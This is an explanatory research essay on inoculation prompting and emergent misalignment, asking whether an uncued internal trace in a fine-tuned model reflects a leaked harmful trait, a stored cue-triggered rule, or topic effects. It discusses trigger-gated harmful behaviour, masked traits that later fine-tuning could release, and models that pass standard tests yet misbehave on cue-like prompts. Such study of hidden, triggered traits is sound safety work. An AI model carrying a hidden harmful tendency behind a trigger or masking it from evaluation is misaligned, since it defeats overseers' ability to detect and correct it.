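# Representing a conditional policy versus holding a global disposition in fine-tuned language models

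## The problem of an internal trace without the behavior

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specialized set of examples, can teach a model to behave differently depending on its input. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) produced such models in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Alibaba, each on a different kind of harmful advice (medical, financial, legal, security or extreme sports). Every training example began with the same system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, which read "You are a malicious, evil assistant." On questions unrelated to the training advice, the five models gave harmful answers an average of 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the malicious one.

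Without the prompt, such a model behaves much like the one it started from, but its internal activations differ. A larger model of the same family was fine-tuned on harmful medical advice with the same prompt. Given an ordinary question without that prompt, its activations still differ from the original model's. Part of the difference is in the direction of the activations of a model that gives harmful answers in every context (the section "Models inoculated against harmful medical advice" has the measurements).

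The malicious sentence is the *cue* here, a feature of the input that accompanied the behavior in training. Inputs without it are *uncued*. The *trait* is the behavioral tendency that training instills, in this case giving harmful answers. An *uncued trace* is any measurable internal difference related to the trait on uncued inputs, whatever its cause.

There are three ways to read such a trace. The trait may have leaked, meaning that training moved the model's general tendencies toward harm, though not far enough to change its answers. A tendency to show the trait across contexts, with or without the cue, is a *global disposition*, and a trace that reflects the trait itself is *representational leakage*. (*Behavioral leakage* is the plainer case in which the trait turns up in uncued answers.)

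Alternatively, the model may only be encoding the *conditional policy* it learned, which is to show the trait if the cue is present and otherwise behave normally. To follow this policy, the network must compute something that differs between cued and uncued inputs, and its value on uncued inputs need not match what the original model computed. The trace would then represent only the absence of the cue.

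The trace may also have little to do with either the trait or the rule. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples on one subject, in one format, leaves a trace whatever the quality of the advice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) documents such traces on unrelated web text. In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the difference in activations before and after fine-tuning, measured on the first few words of random pages, decoded to terms such as "stocks" and "investments". A real trace may reflect a mix of the trait, the rule, and the subject and format of the training data, and the question is then how much each contributes.

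### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, that passes from one layer to the next. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it back, so the vector is a running total. Researchers call this vector the *residual stream*, and its values at a given layer and token are the model's *activations* at that point. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is often used in experiments in this area, has 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

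A model's *weights* are the stored parameters that determine what each layer adds. They stay the same from one input to the next. Fine-tuning changes them, often by training a small correction (a "LoRA adapter") alongside the frozen originals. *Activations* are the values the weights produce for a particular text. An experimenter can see what this training did by running the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning, then subtracting one set of activations from the other at each layer and token. Since the text is identical, the difference comes from the fine-tuning.

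The result is several thousand numbers for each token. The experimenter can tell from these that something changed, but not what. To test whether the change is related to the trait, they need a direction to measure it against.

### How a trait direction is computed

A *trait direction* is a vector in the model's activations that separates showing the trait from not showing it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes the basic method: record activations while the model exhibits the trait, record them while it does not, and take the difference. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, spell out the steps for the trait "evil". They prompt a model to answer provocative questions in an evil persona, have a second model discard the answers that miss the mark, and collect a set of non-evil answers in the same way. They then run the model under study on both sets,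 average the activations over all response tokens at each layer, and subtract:

v = (mean activation, trait answers) − (mean activation, opposite answers)

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use 50 pairs of harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. They average within each answer first so that long answers don't get more weight, then scale the vector to unit length.

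For example, suppose the residual stream were only three numbers wide. Two harmful answers have average activations (4, 5, 1) and (6, 5, 3), with mean (5, 5, 2). Two harmless answers have (1, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 2), with mean (2, 1, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5, so the direction at unit length is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number varies among the answers but has the same average in both groups, so the direction's third component is 0.

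The *projection* of an activation is how far it lies along the direction. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For the activation (2, 1, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2.0. The table applies this calculation to four invented models reading the same uncued question.

| Model | Activation | Projection | Change from original |
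|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1, 1) | 2.0 | – |
| Fine-tuned on harmful advice, no cue in training | (5, 5, 1) | 7.0 | +5.0 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful advice behind a cue | (3, 2, 4) | 3.4 | +1.4 |
| Fine-tuned on correct advice, no cue in training | (3, 2, 2) | 3.4 | +1.4 |

The model trained to give harmful advice only after a cue has a trace of 1.4 without the cue, which is 28% of the shift in the model that is harmful everywhere. The model fine-tuned on correct advice moved by the same amount and has no harmful trait to leak, so the trace alone doesn't show that the cued model has a weak form of the trait. The projection also leaves out most of the cued model's change, including the largest part (from 1 to 4 in the third number), which is orthogonal to the direction. Some studies instead report the cosine similarity between activation and direction, which measures the angle between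 them and disregards length. Haseeb and Tahir found that fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice changed this similarity by 0.076 at layer 23.

Whether a projection tracks the trait depends on how the direction was built. Harmful and harmless answers tend to differ in wording and subject as well as harmfulness, and Haseeb and Tahir caution that their vector may also encode content or style. The problem is worse when an experimenter builds the direction by subtracting the original model's mean activation from that of a harmful fine-tune, because the two models differ in everything the fine-tuning taught, including medical vocabulary. To reduce this contamination, Nadaf has the model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt that presents the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that presents the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the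 response is the same both times, the difference in activations over its tokens reflects who is supposedly speaking. The small set of directions that Nadaf extracted this way overlapped by about 18% with a comparable set for style and by about 10% with one for topic.

Researchers usually check a direction by *steering*, adding the vector to the activations while the model writes to see whether the trait appears. Anthropic reports that steering with the "evil" vector made a model talk about unethical acts. In Haseeb and Tahir's model fine-tuned on reckless sports advice, steering raised the number of harmful answers from 30 to 48 out of 80. This is good evidence that the direction contains something that drives the behavior. But not every shift along the direction may be a shift toward the behavior, since a vector that mixes harmfulness with medical phrasing would pass the same test because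 of its harmful part.

### Emergent misalignment

The harmful answers in these experiments mostly concern subjects that the training data did not cover. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning on narrow harmful data can produce broad harmful behavior, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. Nadaf cites a rate of 20% harmful answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When Betley's group presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared, so the flawed code cannot be the whole cause. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced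 the result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct answers in the same fields had no such effect.

Most later studies use the same scoring method. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. Kwon and colleagues used these thresholds to get the figures of 1.2% and 48.1%.

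### Inoculation prompting

Two groups introduced *inoculation prompting* as a countermeasure in October 2025. The trainer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to the training examples, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) first tested it on two harmless traits, using math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish.", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. A sentence describing the assistant as malicious also reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) tested the method on code that games its tests, skewed sentiment ratings, agreement with mistaken users, and abusive replies. Instructions that drew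 out the behavior more strongly before training usually protected against it better afterward.

How to read an internal trace depends on why inoculation prompting works. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. If that fully explains the method, little of the trait should enter the default behavior. But they also say that inoculated models might learn to express the trait only when a contextual trigger is present, and that traits can still "leak" into the default persona. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a LessWrong post, calls the trigger effect conditionalization, meaning that after fine-tuning the trait appears much more strongly when the prompt contains a particular pattern than across a range of prompts without it. In several of the post's experiments,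 fixed prompts irrelevant to the trait also suppressed it, which the surprise explanation does not predict.

Grant and colleagues found a different balance when they fine-tuned a model on "evil" answers. Random and neutral sentences left 97% and 95% of the trait in place, while prompts that asked for evil lowered its score from about 92 to about 32 on a 100-point scale. Most of what remained disappeared when the system prompt at evaluation differed from the one in training. Learned dependence on context therefore explains at least part of the effect, and its share seems to vary with the setup. An inoculated model could plausibly hold a conditional policy, a weakened global disposition, or some of both.

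### Why uncued outputs cannot decide

All three readings predict normal answers when the cue is absent. More uncued testing can reveal leakage if the leak is large enough to affect the answers, but it cannot distinguish a stored rule from a mark left by the training topic. Testing can also miss a low rate of harmful answers. If a model gives none in 400 independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at 95% confidence. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that any report of "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed. He also found that answers need not follow internal change smoothly. In one model that reasons before it answers, internal measurements shifted steadily as the harmful share of the training data grew, but the answers did not change until that share reached 90%.

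Restoring the cue does not distinguish a conditional policy from a leaked trait, because both would produce harmful answers. If the cue is as explicit as the malicious-assistant sentence, those answers may not even result from the fine-tuning, since a chat model without that fine-tuning also obeys the instruction to some extent.

Comparing models is more informative. A *matched control* is a model trained identically except for the one factor under test. One control might be trained on correct advice in the same format, to estimate how much of the trace comes from the subject matter. Another might be trained on the harmful advice with no cue, to measure the trace that accompanies a global disposition. These are the second and fourth rows of the table above. Distinguishing a rule from a faint disposition is harder and requires a clearer idea of what each would look like inside a network.

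### What turns on the answer

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to deploy would act differently on each reading. If the trait has leaked, the risk is not tied to any particular input. An unusual conversation or a later round of fine-tuning might bring the behavior out, so the sensible response is to retrain the model or hold it back. If the model has stored a rule, ordinary use may be safe, and the danger lies in inputs that contain the cue or that the model treats as equivalent to it. The developer would then look for those inputs and test or block them. If the trace comes from the training topic, there is nothing to repair, and a developer who treats it as a warning could discard a sound model.

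These situations can arise outside the laboratory. Dubiński and colleagues note that developers have already used inoculation prompting in the post-training of frontier models. They also found that models that pass the standard tests can give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the training data, so a clean result creates "false confidence". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of one developer's argument that its model could not scheme against its overseers, objects that behavioral tests of a black-box model cannot alone provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment decision. *Position* (2026) adds that behavioral evidence is weakest on hidden objectives, where governance documents rely on it most. Both papers give reasons to look inside the model, but an assessor who finds a projection of +1.4 there still needs to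 compare it with the projection from a model fine-tuned on harmless data.

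## What a conditional rule requires and what a disposition is

A model that follows a conditional policy must encode it in its weights. If fine-tuning has made harmful advice more likely after the malicious-assistant sentence, something in the model's parameters must produce that effect. The case for reading an uncued trace as a stored rule assumes that a careful measurement should therefore find some sign of the rule. But an uncued trace is a change in activations on inputs that lack the sentence, and a model can encode the whole rule in its weights without any such change.

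### A gate that stays closed

A model that follows a conditional policy needs some part of its network to detect whether the cue is present, and a link from that part to the trait. Detecting the cue may take no training, because the original model's activations already differ when the system prompt describes an evil assistant. Fine-tuning may only have to build or strengthen the link.

The link can work as a gate that passes nothing on when the cue is absent. A LoRA adapter makes a convenient example. In its simplest form, the adapter measures how far the incoming activation x lies along one direction, a, and adds that multiple of another direction, b, to the layer's output:

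change = (a · x) b

Suppose the vector a detects the cue and the vector b is ten times the unit-length trait direction. The table shows three invented models that differ only in the value of a · x on uncued inputs.

| Model | a · x with cue | a · x without cue | Shift toward trait with cue | Shift toward trait without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of the cue gives zero | 1 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
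| Absence of the cue gives a negative value | 1 | −0.2 | +10 | −2 |
| Ordinary prompts partly resemble the cue | 1 | 0.1 | +10 | +1 |

If shifts of 1 or 2 are too small to alter the answers, all three models follow the same rule. Without the cue, the model in the top row shows no shift, and the model in the middle row shifts away from the trait. In the bottom row, the trait direction is slightly active without the cue, which counts as representational leakage even though the rule's own mechanism causes it.

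A model that follows a conditional rule may therefore show a trace when the cue is absent, but it need not. An analyst who finds a trace cannot explain it by saying that the model had to store the rule somewhere. A missing trace also does not show that the model has no trigger.

The way experimenters train these models gives little reason to expect a perfect gate. In inoculation prompting, every training example contains the cue, so the "otherwise behave normally" half of the policy never appears in the data. The original model already behaves normally, and training only needs to preserve that behavior, but nothing in the data penalizes drift on uncued inputs. Adding uncued examples with normal answers would penalize abnormal outputs, but not internal changes that don't affect the output.

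A rule with an explicit "otherwise" may need more. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave three open-weight models prompts with rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They then copied activations from one prompt's run into another's. At certain middle layers, copying from a prompt where the condition was false into one where it was true changed the answer almost every time. Copying from a prompt with the two answer words exchanged, but the condition still true, almost never did. The activations at those layers therefore carried the truth or falsity of the condition separately from the answer. This is good evidence that a model can represent an unmet condition and use it. But these models read the rule in the prompt, and both branches called for a specific new answer. A fine-tuned model whose "otherwise" branch is its old behavior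 may have no need of such a signal. (The section "How models compute a prompted rule and a trained trigger" covers the mechanisms, including the difference between a feature that detects the cue and one that drives the behavior.)

### Three terms in an uncued trace

The three readings from the previous section can be written as three parts of one sum. For an uncued input x, let Δ(x) be the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's. Then

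Δ(x) = t(x) + r(x) + ℓ(x)

where t is the shift that comes from the topic and format of the training data, r is the part that encodes the rule, and ℓ is the leaked trait. Any of the three may be zero. The projection of a sum on the trait direction v is the sum of the projections, so

v · Δ = v · t + v · r + v · ℓ

The following numbers are invented. They use the direction from the earlier example, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

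| Term | Vector | Projection on v |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and format, t | (1, 1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Rule, r | (1, 0, 2) | 0.6 |
| Leaked trait, ℓ | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.0 |
| Total, Δ | (2.6, 1.8, 3) | 3.0 |

An experimenter can measure only the bottom row. Just a third of the 3.0 projection comes from the trait, so the projection alone makes the move toward the trait look larger than it is. The rule term adds 0.6 because the activations that signal "no cue" happen to overlap with the trait direction.

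The obvious control is a harmless fine-tune with the same questions, format and cue (the malicious system prompt), but with correct answers. This model should acquire the topic and format term. It has no harmful trait to leak and no rule connecting the cue to harm. Subtracting its change from the total gives (2.6, 1.8, 3) − (1, 1, 1) = (1.6, 0.8, 2), with a projection of 1.6.

That remainder is r + ℓ, and the measurement can't separate the two terms. In the example, 0.6 came from the rule and 1.0 from the trait by assumption. But a rule term of (1.6, 0.8, 2) and no leaked trait would give the same remainder. So would a rule term of (0, 0, 2), which has no projection, and a leaked trait of (1.6, 0.8, 0). A harmless control can therefore show that a trace is more than topic and format, but not that the excess is the trait.

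Even the first subtraction is approximate. A model trained to give correct advice under an instruction to be evil may learn to disregard that instruction. That is also a rule about the cue, and learning it may have its own effect on the model. Training on correct advice under a neutral prompt avoids this but changes the format. Correct and harmful advice also differ in vocabulary, so the topic terms may not match exactly. Running both controls several times each would show how much the remainder depends on the choice of control.

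Another possible control keeps the cue and changes the trait, for example by training the model to answer in capitals after the malicious sentence. Because the cue is the same, this control might reproduce any part of r that represents the cue's absence, but it would not reproduce any part that concerns harmful advice.

### A model that knows the rule without following it

Separating r from ℓ requires a model that has the rule but not the trait. An experimenter could make one by training a model on documents that describe the rule. The documents would say that a certain assistant gives dangerous medical advice when its system prompt contains the malicious sentence and answers normally otherwise, but they would include no dangerous advice. To keep the topic and format term comparable, the experimenter would mix in the correct medical answers from the harmless control.

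Here, a model "knows" the rule if it can state the rule when asked and can predict what the assistant would do with new prompts. The experimenter would have to check both abilities. They would also have to check that, with the malicious sentence in place, the model's own answers are no more harmful than those of the harmless control, because training on descriptions of a behavior could conceivably instill the behavior. A model that started to follow the rule would no longer serve as a control.

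In the numerical example, a successful control would have a change of t + r = (2, 1, 3) and a projection of 2.0. Subtracting 2.0 from 3.0 leaves 1.0, which is the leaked trait. If the control's projection were also 3.0, nothing would be left to attribute to leakage.

This control follows from the argument about the three terms, but it has a weakness. A network might store a rule it can report in a different form from a rule that governs its answers, and the two forms might affect uncued activations differently. If the control showed no trace beyond topic and format, that could be because descriptions don't produce the form that governs answers. A match would be more informative, because it would mean that a model with no tendency to show the trait, even when cued, can have the same trace. The trace would then not be sufficient evidence of leakage.

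The controls also define the three terms in practice. The topic and format term is the change in the harmless fine-tune, the rule term is the additional change in the model trained on descriptions, and the leaked trait is the remaining change. The three terms therefore add up exactly to the total change, but the last one includes everything the controls fail to match, such as chance differences between training runs. A remainder of 1.0 would be little evidence of a leaked trait if repeated runs of the same training differed by that much.

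### Fitting a rule and following it

A similar problem arose in linguistics. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined Danish boys who learn English at two schools, each teaching a different system of grammar. Both systems count the same sentences as correct, so the boys end up sounding alike. Each system *fits* every boy's speech because it describes that speech truly, but it *guides* only the half who learned it, because guidance is "a matter of cause and effect". Quine also required that a guided speaker know the rule and be able to state it.

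By this standard, a model trained on cued examples may fit its rule without being guided by it, because it may be unable to state the rule. The model trained on descriptions can state a rule that its own answers do not fit. The claim that a fine-tuned model "encodes the rule" falls somewhere between fitting and guiding, a middle position that Quine also discussed. He attributed to Noam Chomsky and his followers the view that native speakers implicitly follow one grammar rather than another that generates the same sentences. Quine did not rule this out, but he argued that the evidence would have to come from speakers' dispositions to behave in observable ways, and from more than their verdicts on which sentences are well formed. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King disputes what he describes as a general consensus that Chomsky answered the criticism adequately.

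Several rules fit a model that gives harmful answers after the malicious sentence and normal answers after an empty prompt. The rule might be "give harmful answers after this sentence" or "give harmful answers after anything that describes a villain". New prompts can distinguish these two (the evidence is in the section "Prompts that resemble the cue without matching it"). A third possible rule is "always give harmful answers, but suppress them when the sentence is absent". No behavioral test can distinguish this rule from the first, because both produce the same answers on every possible prompt.

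Quine's grammarian could only observe and question speakers. An experimenter can also change a model's activations and observe the effects, which can distinguish rules that agree on every output. But Quine's demand still applies, so anyone who says that a trace encodes a rule has to say which intervention would have a different result if the trace did not encode that rule.

### Dispositions and their triggers

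A conditional policy is also a disposition. Philosophers usually describe a disposition by a response and a triggering condition, as in "disposed to break when struck". Quine objected to defining a verbal disposition by the overall probability that a speaker will utter a sentence. He pointed out that solubility would be a useless concept if it meant the probability of dissolving whether or not the substance was in water. A conditional policy has a response and a trigger, and it differs from a global disposition in how much the trigger includes. A model with the conditional policy is disposed to give harmful advice when asked a question after the malicious sentence, while a model with the global disposition is disposed to give it when asked a question, with or without that sentence.

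Dispositions also come in degrees. On one analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) attributes to Manley and Wasserman, an object is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases that meet the triggering condition. Researchers score language models in a similar way, by the share of test answers that are harmful. The entry notes that it is hard to say how the possible cases should be weighted. An evaluator sets the weighting by choosing the test questions and prompts, so the 1.2% rate that Kwon and colleagues found with an empty prompt describes the disposition relative to that selection. Measuring a global disposition requires a much wider range of contexts than an empty prompt.

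### Masked traits and absent traits

A model may have a disposition even if it answers normally, because something may prevent the disposition from showing. C. B. Martin used this point in 1994 to attack the simplest analysis of dispositions, on which a thing is disposed to respond in some way if and only if it would respond that way when triggered. In one version of his example, a live wire is connected to a device called an electro-fink, which makes the wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Lewis (1997) notes in *Finkish Dispositions* that an ordinary fast-acting circuit breaker works in much the same way.

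A *fink* removes a disposition when the trigger arrives, whereas a *mask* leaves the disposition in place and blocks the process that leads to the response. The standard example of a mask is packing material around a fragile glass. The glass stays fragile, but a blow does not break it.

An inoculated model might have a masked trait in this sense. Training would have given it a general tendency toward harmful advice, and something would hold that tendency back whenever the cue is absent. A model with a closed gate gives the same answers, but the process that leads to harmful advice never starts without the cue.

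If the mask is outside the model, such as a filter on its outputs, the model still has the trait, and removing the filter would reveal it. Philosophers disagree about masks that are part of the object. Handfield and Bird argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that an object with a lasting, built-in mask lacks the disposition. In their example, Joon and Jim both drink milk. Joon does not produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks down lactose, so he adds some to his drink. He is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme masks the intolerance. Jim's body makes lactase, and nobody would call him a lactose-intolerant man with a built-in mask. Handfield and Bird accept for the sake of argument that a temporary internal mask, such as milk lining the stomach before a sour meal, might leave a disposition in place.

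Whether a disposition is present depends on which object is being considered. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium above critical mass and a fail-safe mechanism that drops boron rods into it when radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the combination of uranium, rods and working fail-safe is not. On this view, a model whose own weights reliably suppress harmful advice on uncued inputs lacks the global disposition, although some part of its network has it.

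*Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) takes the other side, arguing that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept built-in ones, as should anyone who regards typical dispositions as intrinsic to the objects that have them. Lewis leaned the same way. He thought it was a mistake to reply that an object with a built-in fink really has a compound disposition, in which one state is embedded in another that would remove it. But he rested his case on an example with an external cause, a sorcerer who watches over a glass and will make it unbreakable if anything strikes it.

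Changing the description can also avoid the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, rather than simply when struck. This makes the absence of the mask part of the triggering condition. Applied to a language model, the same change turns "a global disposition that the absence of the cue masks" into "a disposition to give harmful advice when the cue is present". Determining whether a trait has leaked therefore requires examining the mechanism, not choosing between the words "policy" and "disposition".

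Handfield and Bird's reactor is relevant to safety assessment whichever side is right. The complete system is safe while the fail-safe works, but an engineer still needs to know that it contains uranium. Similarly, if a model contains an active tendency and a separate part that suppresses it, later fine-tuning could damage the suppressing part so that the trait appears without the cue. In a model that reasons before it answers, the reasoning itself could suppress the tendency (see "Internal drift compared with a harmless fine-tune" for a possible case).

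Disabling parts of the model could therefore help distinguish a masked trait from a closed gate. If the trait is masked, disabling the part that suppresses it should be enough to produce harmful answers on uncued inputs. If the gate is closed, disabling parts should not have this effect, and the experimenter would need to supply the missing activation to get harmful answers. However, a network could also implement the conditional policy with a mask, keeping the trait on by default and using the cue to switch off whatever suppresses it. Such a model would have both a rule and a leaked trait, so there would be no point in asking which one its trace reflects.

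### Criteria for representation

To say that a trace encodes the rule or the trait is to say that the activations represent something, which is more than saying that they differ from the original model's. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- *Information*: the activations bear information about the property. The test is whether a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, can predict the property.
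- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task. The test is to change the activation so that successful probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activation can be wrong about the property for a particular input. If it is, correcting it should improve the output.

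On Harding's account, information depends on the pattern of activations across many inputs, so a single activation carries none. Traces that measure the change only on uncued inputs therefore cannot show that the model represents the cue's absence, because nothing in them varies with the cue. Showing that requires cued inputs for comparison. Similarly, a shift along the trait direction that is identical on every input is a difference between two models, and does not by itself carry information about any input.

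The use criterion separates the readings more directly, because they predict different effects of removing the trace from uncued activations. If the trace signals that the cue is absent, and the model relies on this signal to answer normally, removing it should make harmful answers more common. If the trace is a weak form of the trait, removing it should make harmful answers rarer, or change nothing if there were already none. A null result would be ambiguous, since the model might also represent the cue's absence without using that information.

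The two readings also explain the occasional harmful answers on uncued inputs differently. If the model represents the cue and uses that representation, some of these answers could result from misrepresentation, where the activations wrongly indicate that the cue is present. Correcting those activations should restore a normal answer. A leaked trait would produce harmful answers even when the model correctly represents the cue as absent.

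The intervention is difficult in practice because Harding's full definition requires it to leave information about every other property unchanged, a requirement she expects experimenters to relax. If a trace mixes the rule with medical vocabulary, removing it would damage both, and damage to either could then make the answers worse. She also leaves open which probes plausibly approximate how the rest of the network reads the activations.

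*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. This is a serious limitation here because a global disposition is by definition a tendency across contexts, so showing that a model uses some feature while answering medical questions is only a first step toward establishing one. The paper also rejects the misrepresentation criterion as unnecessary.

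Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give criteria that explicitly address generality. They treat belief as an internal marking of sentences as true or false, and propose four conditions that a representation can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate on questions where the model can be expected to know the truth. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change the result and negating the sentence reverses it. It should be uniform, meaning that the same decoding method works across subjects. Finally, the model should use it to determine its output. They see Harding's information and use criteria as close counterparts of accuracy and use, and consider misrepresentation redundant for their purpose.

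None of the four is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein cite their earlier tests of probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original data.

The coherence and uniformity criteria for beliefs can be adapted to traits, even though a trait is not a belief and giving harmful advice is neither true nor false. If a shift along the trait direction reflects a global disposition, it should persist when the question is reworded (coherence) and appear on cooking and poetry as well as medicine (uniformity). A shift that depended on the phrasing would be poor evidence of a general tendency. However, uniformity cannot rule out the topic and format term, because the traces of narrow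 fine-tuning described earlier also appeared on unrelated web text.

Researchers questioned what probes find before this debate began. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, in which a probe learns arbitrary labels for words. A probe that does well on both the control task and the real property may be memorizing, so its success is weak evidence about the model. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead measured how much usable information a representation adds beyond a baseline. Both methods addressed whether a property can be read from activations. In an uncued trace, several causes could make the same property readable, and better-controlled probes do not solve this harder problem.

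### What each reading predicts

The table gives the predictions for pure cases. A trace with several sources would produce intermediate results, and a rule with a perfectly closed gate would leave no trace to test. "Amplify" means a moderate increase, because a rule term that overlaps with the trait direction could produce harmful answers if strengthened enough.

| Test | Leaked trait | Encoded rule | Topic and format |
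|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on correct advice under the same cue | Smaller trace | Smaller trace | Same trace |
| Train a model to state the rule without following it | Smaller trace | Same trace, if descriptions produce the operative form of the rule | Same trace, if the training text matches |
| Subtract the topic term and compare with a model that is harmful in every context | Similar direction, smaller size | Different direction, apart from incidental overlap | Nothing left to compare |
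| Remove the trace on uncued inputs | Harmful answers, if any, become rarer | No change, or more harmful answers | No change in harmfulness |
| Amplify the trace on uncued inputs | More harmful answers | No increase in harmful answers | More of the training data's subject and style |
| Disable parts that suppress the trait | Harmful answers without the cue, if the trait is masked | No change, if the cue switches the trait on | No change |
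| Make the uncued prompt more like the cue | Little change in the trace | Trace changes with the resemblance | Little change in the trace |

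## How models compute a prompted rule and a trained trigger

Researchers have traced a conditional rule through a language model in two cases where they knew exactly what the rule was. In one, the prompt states the rule. In the other, the developers planted a trigger phrase in the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. Knowing the rule lets an experimenter check whether a measurement finds the signal that the model uses, which is much harder when the experimenter only suspects that a trait has leaked.

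### Activation patching

Studies of both cases use *activation patching*, which tests what a particular activation contributes to the output. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, the donor, and saves its activations. They then run the model on a second prompt, replace the activation at a chosen layer and token with the saved one, and let the run continue as usual. If the output moves toward the donor's output, the copied activation carried information about a difference between the prompts that affects the output.

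Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying an activation from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark or its location. The method cannot find the parts of the model that handle English sentences or questions about places, because the model uses those parts equally for both prompts. A patching result therefore applies only to the kinds of prompts the experimenter compared.

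The direction of copying also matters, because an experimenter who copies in only one direction can miss part of the mechanism. Suppose a model gives harmful advice after a cue. Copying an activation from a cued run into an uncued run tests whether that activation is enough to produce the harmful answer. Copying from an uncued run into a cued run tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary. If the cue sets off two separate signals and the harmful answer requires both, adding only one to an uncued run has no effect, but removing either one from a cued run restores the normal answer. If either signal is enough by itself, adding one to an uncued run produces the harmful answer, but removing only one from a cued run has no effect.

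### A rule stated in the prompt

In the dog-or-cat experiment described earlier, Thavarasa and Sukumar's prompt stated the rule ("dog" for numbers above 5, otherwise "cat"), then gave eight worked examples and a new number. They patched the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. In ordinary prompts, a true condition always goes with "dog" and a false one with "cat", so if a patch changes the answer from "dog" to "cat", the copied activation might have carried either the condition's truth value or the word itself.

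To separate the two, they swapped the answer words in some of the donor prompts. The table shows the base prompt and its three donors, with 7 and 3 as example numbers. The last two columns give the base prompt's answer after the copy.

| Prompt | Rule for numbers above 5 | Number | Condition | Model's own answer | Base answer if the layer holds the condition | Base answer if the layer holds the word |
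|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | dog, otherwise cat | 7 | true | dog | – | – |
| Number changed | dog, otherwise cat | 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Words exchanged | cat, otherwise dog | 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Both changed | cat, otherwise dog | 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

In the bottom row, the donor and base prompts both give the answer "dog", so copying an activation that holds the answer word should change nothing. If the activation holds the condition instead, copying it puts the value "false" into a run whose rule maps false to "cat", and the answer changes to "cat", which neither prompt gives on its own.

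Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, showed this pattern. At layers 20 to 22, copying the last token's activation from the prompt with both changes altered the answer at least 97% of the time, while copying it from the prompt with only the words exchanged never did. At layer 23, copying from the prompt with only the words exchanged altered the answer 99% of the time, and copying from the prompt with both changes had no effect. The activation had switched from carrying the condition to carrying the answer within a single layer. The larger Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B have a gap between the two stages. In Qwen3-8B, the condition is clearest at layer 23, and the answer word replaces it at layer 30.

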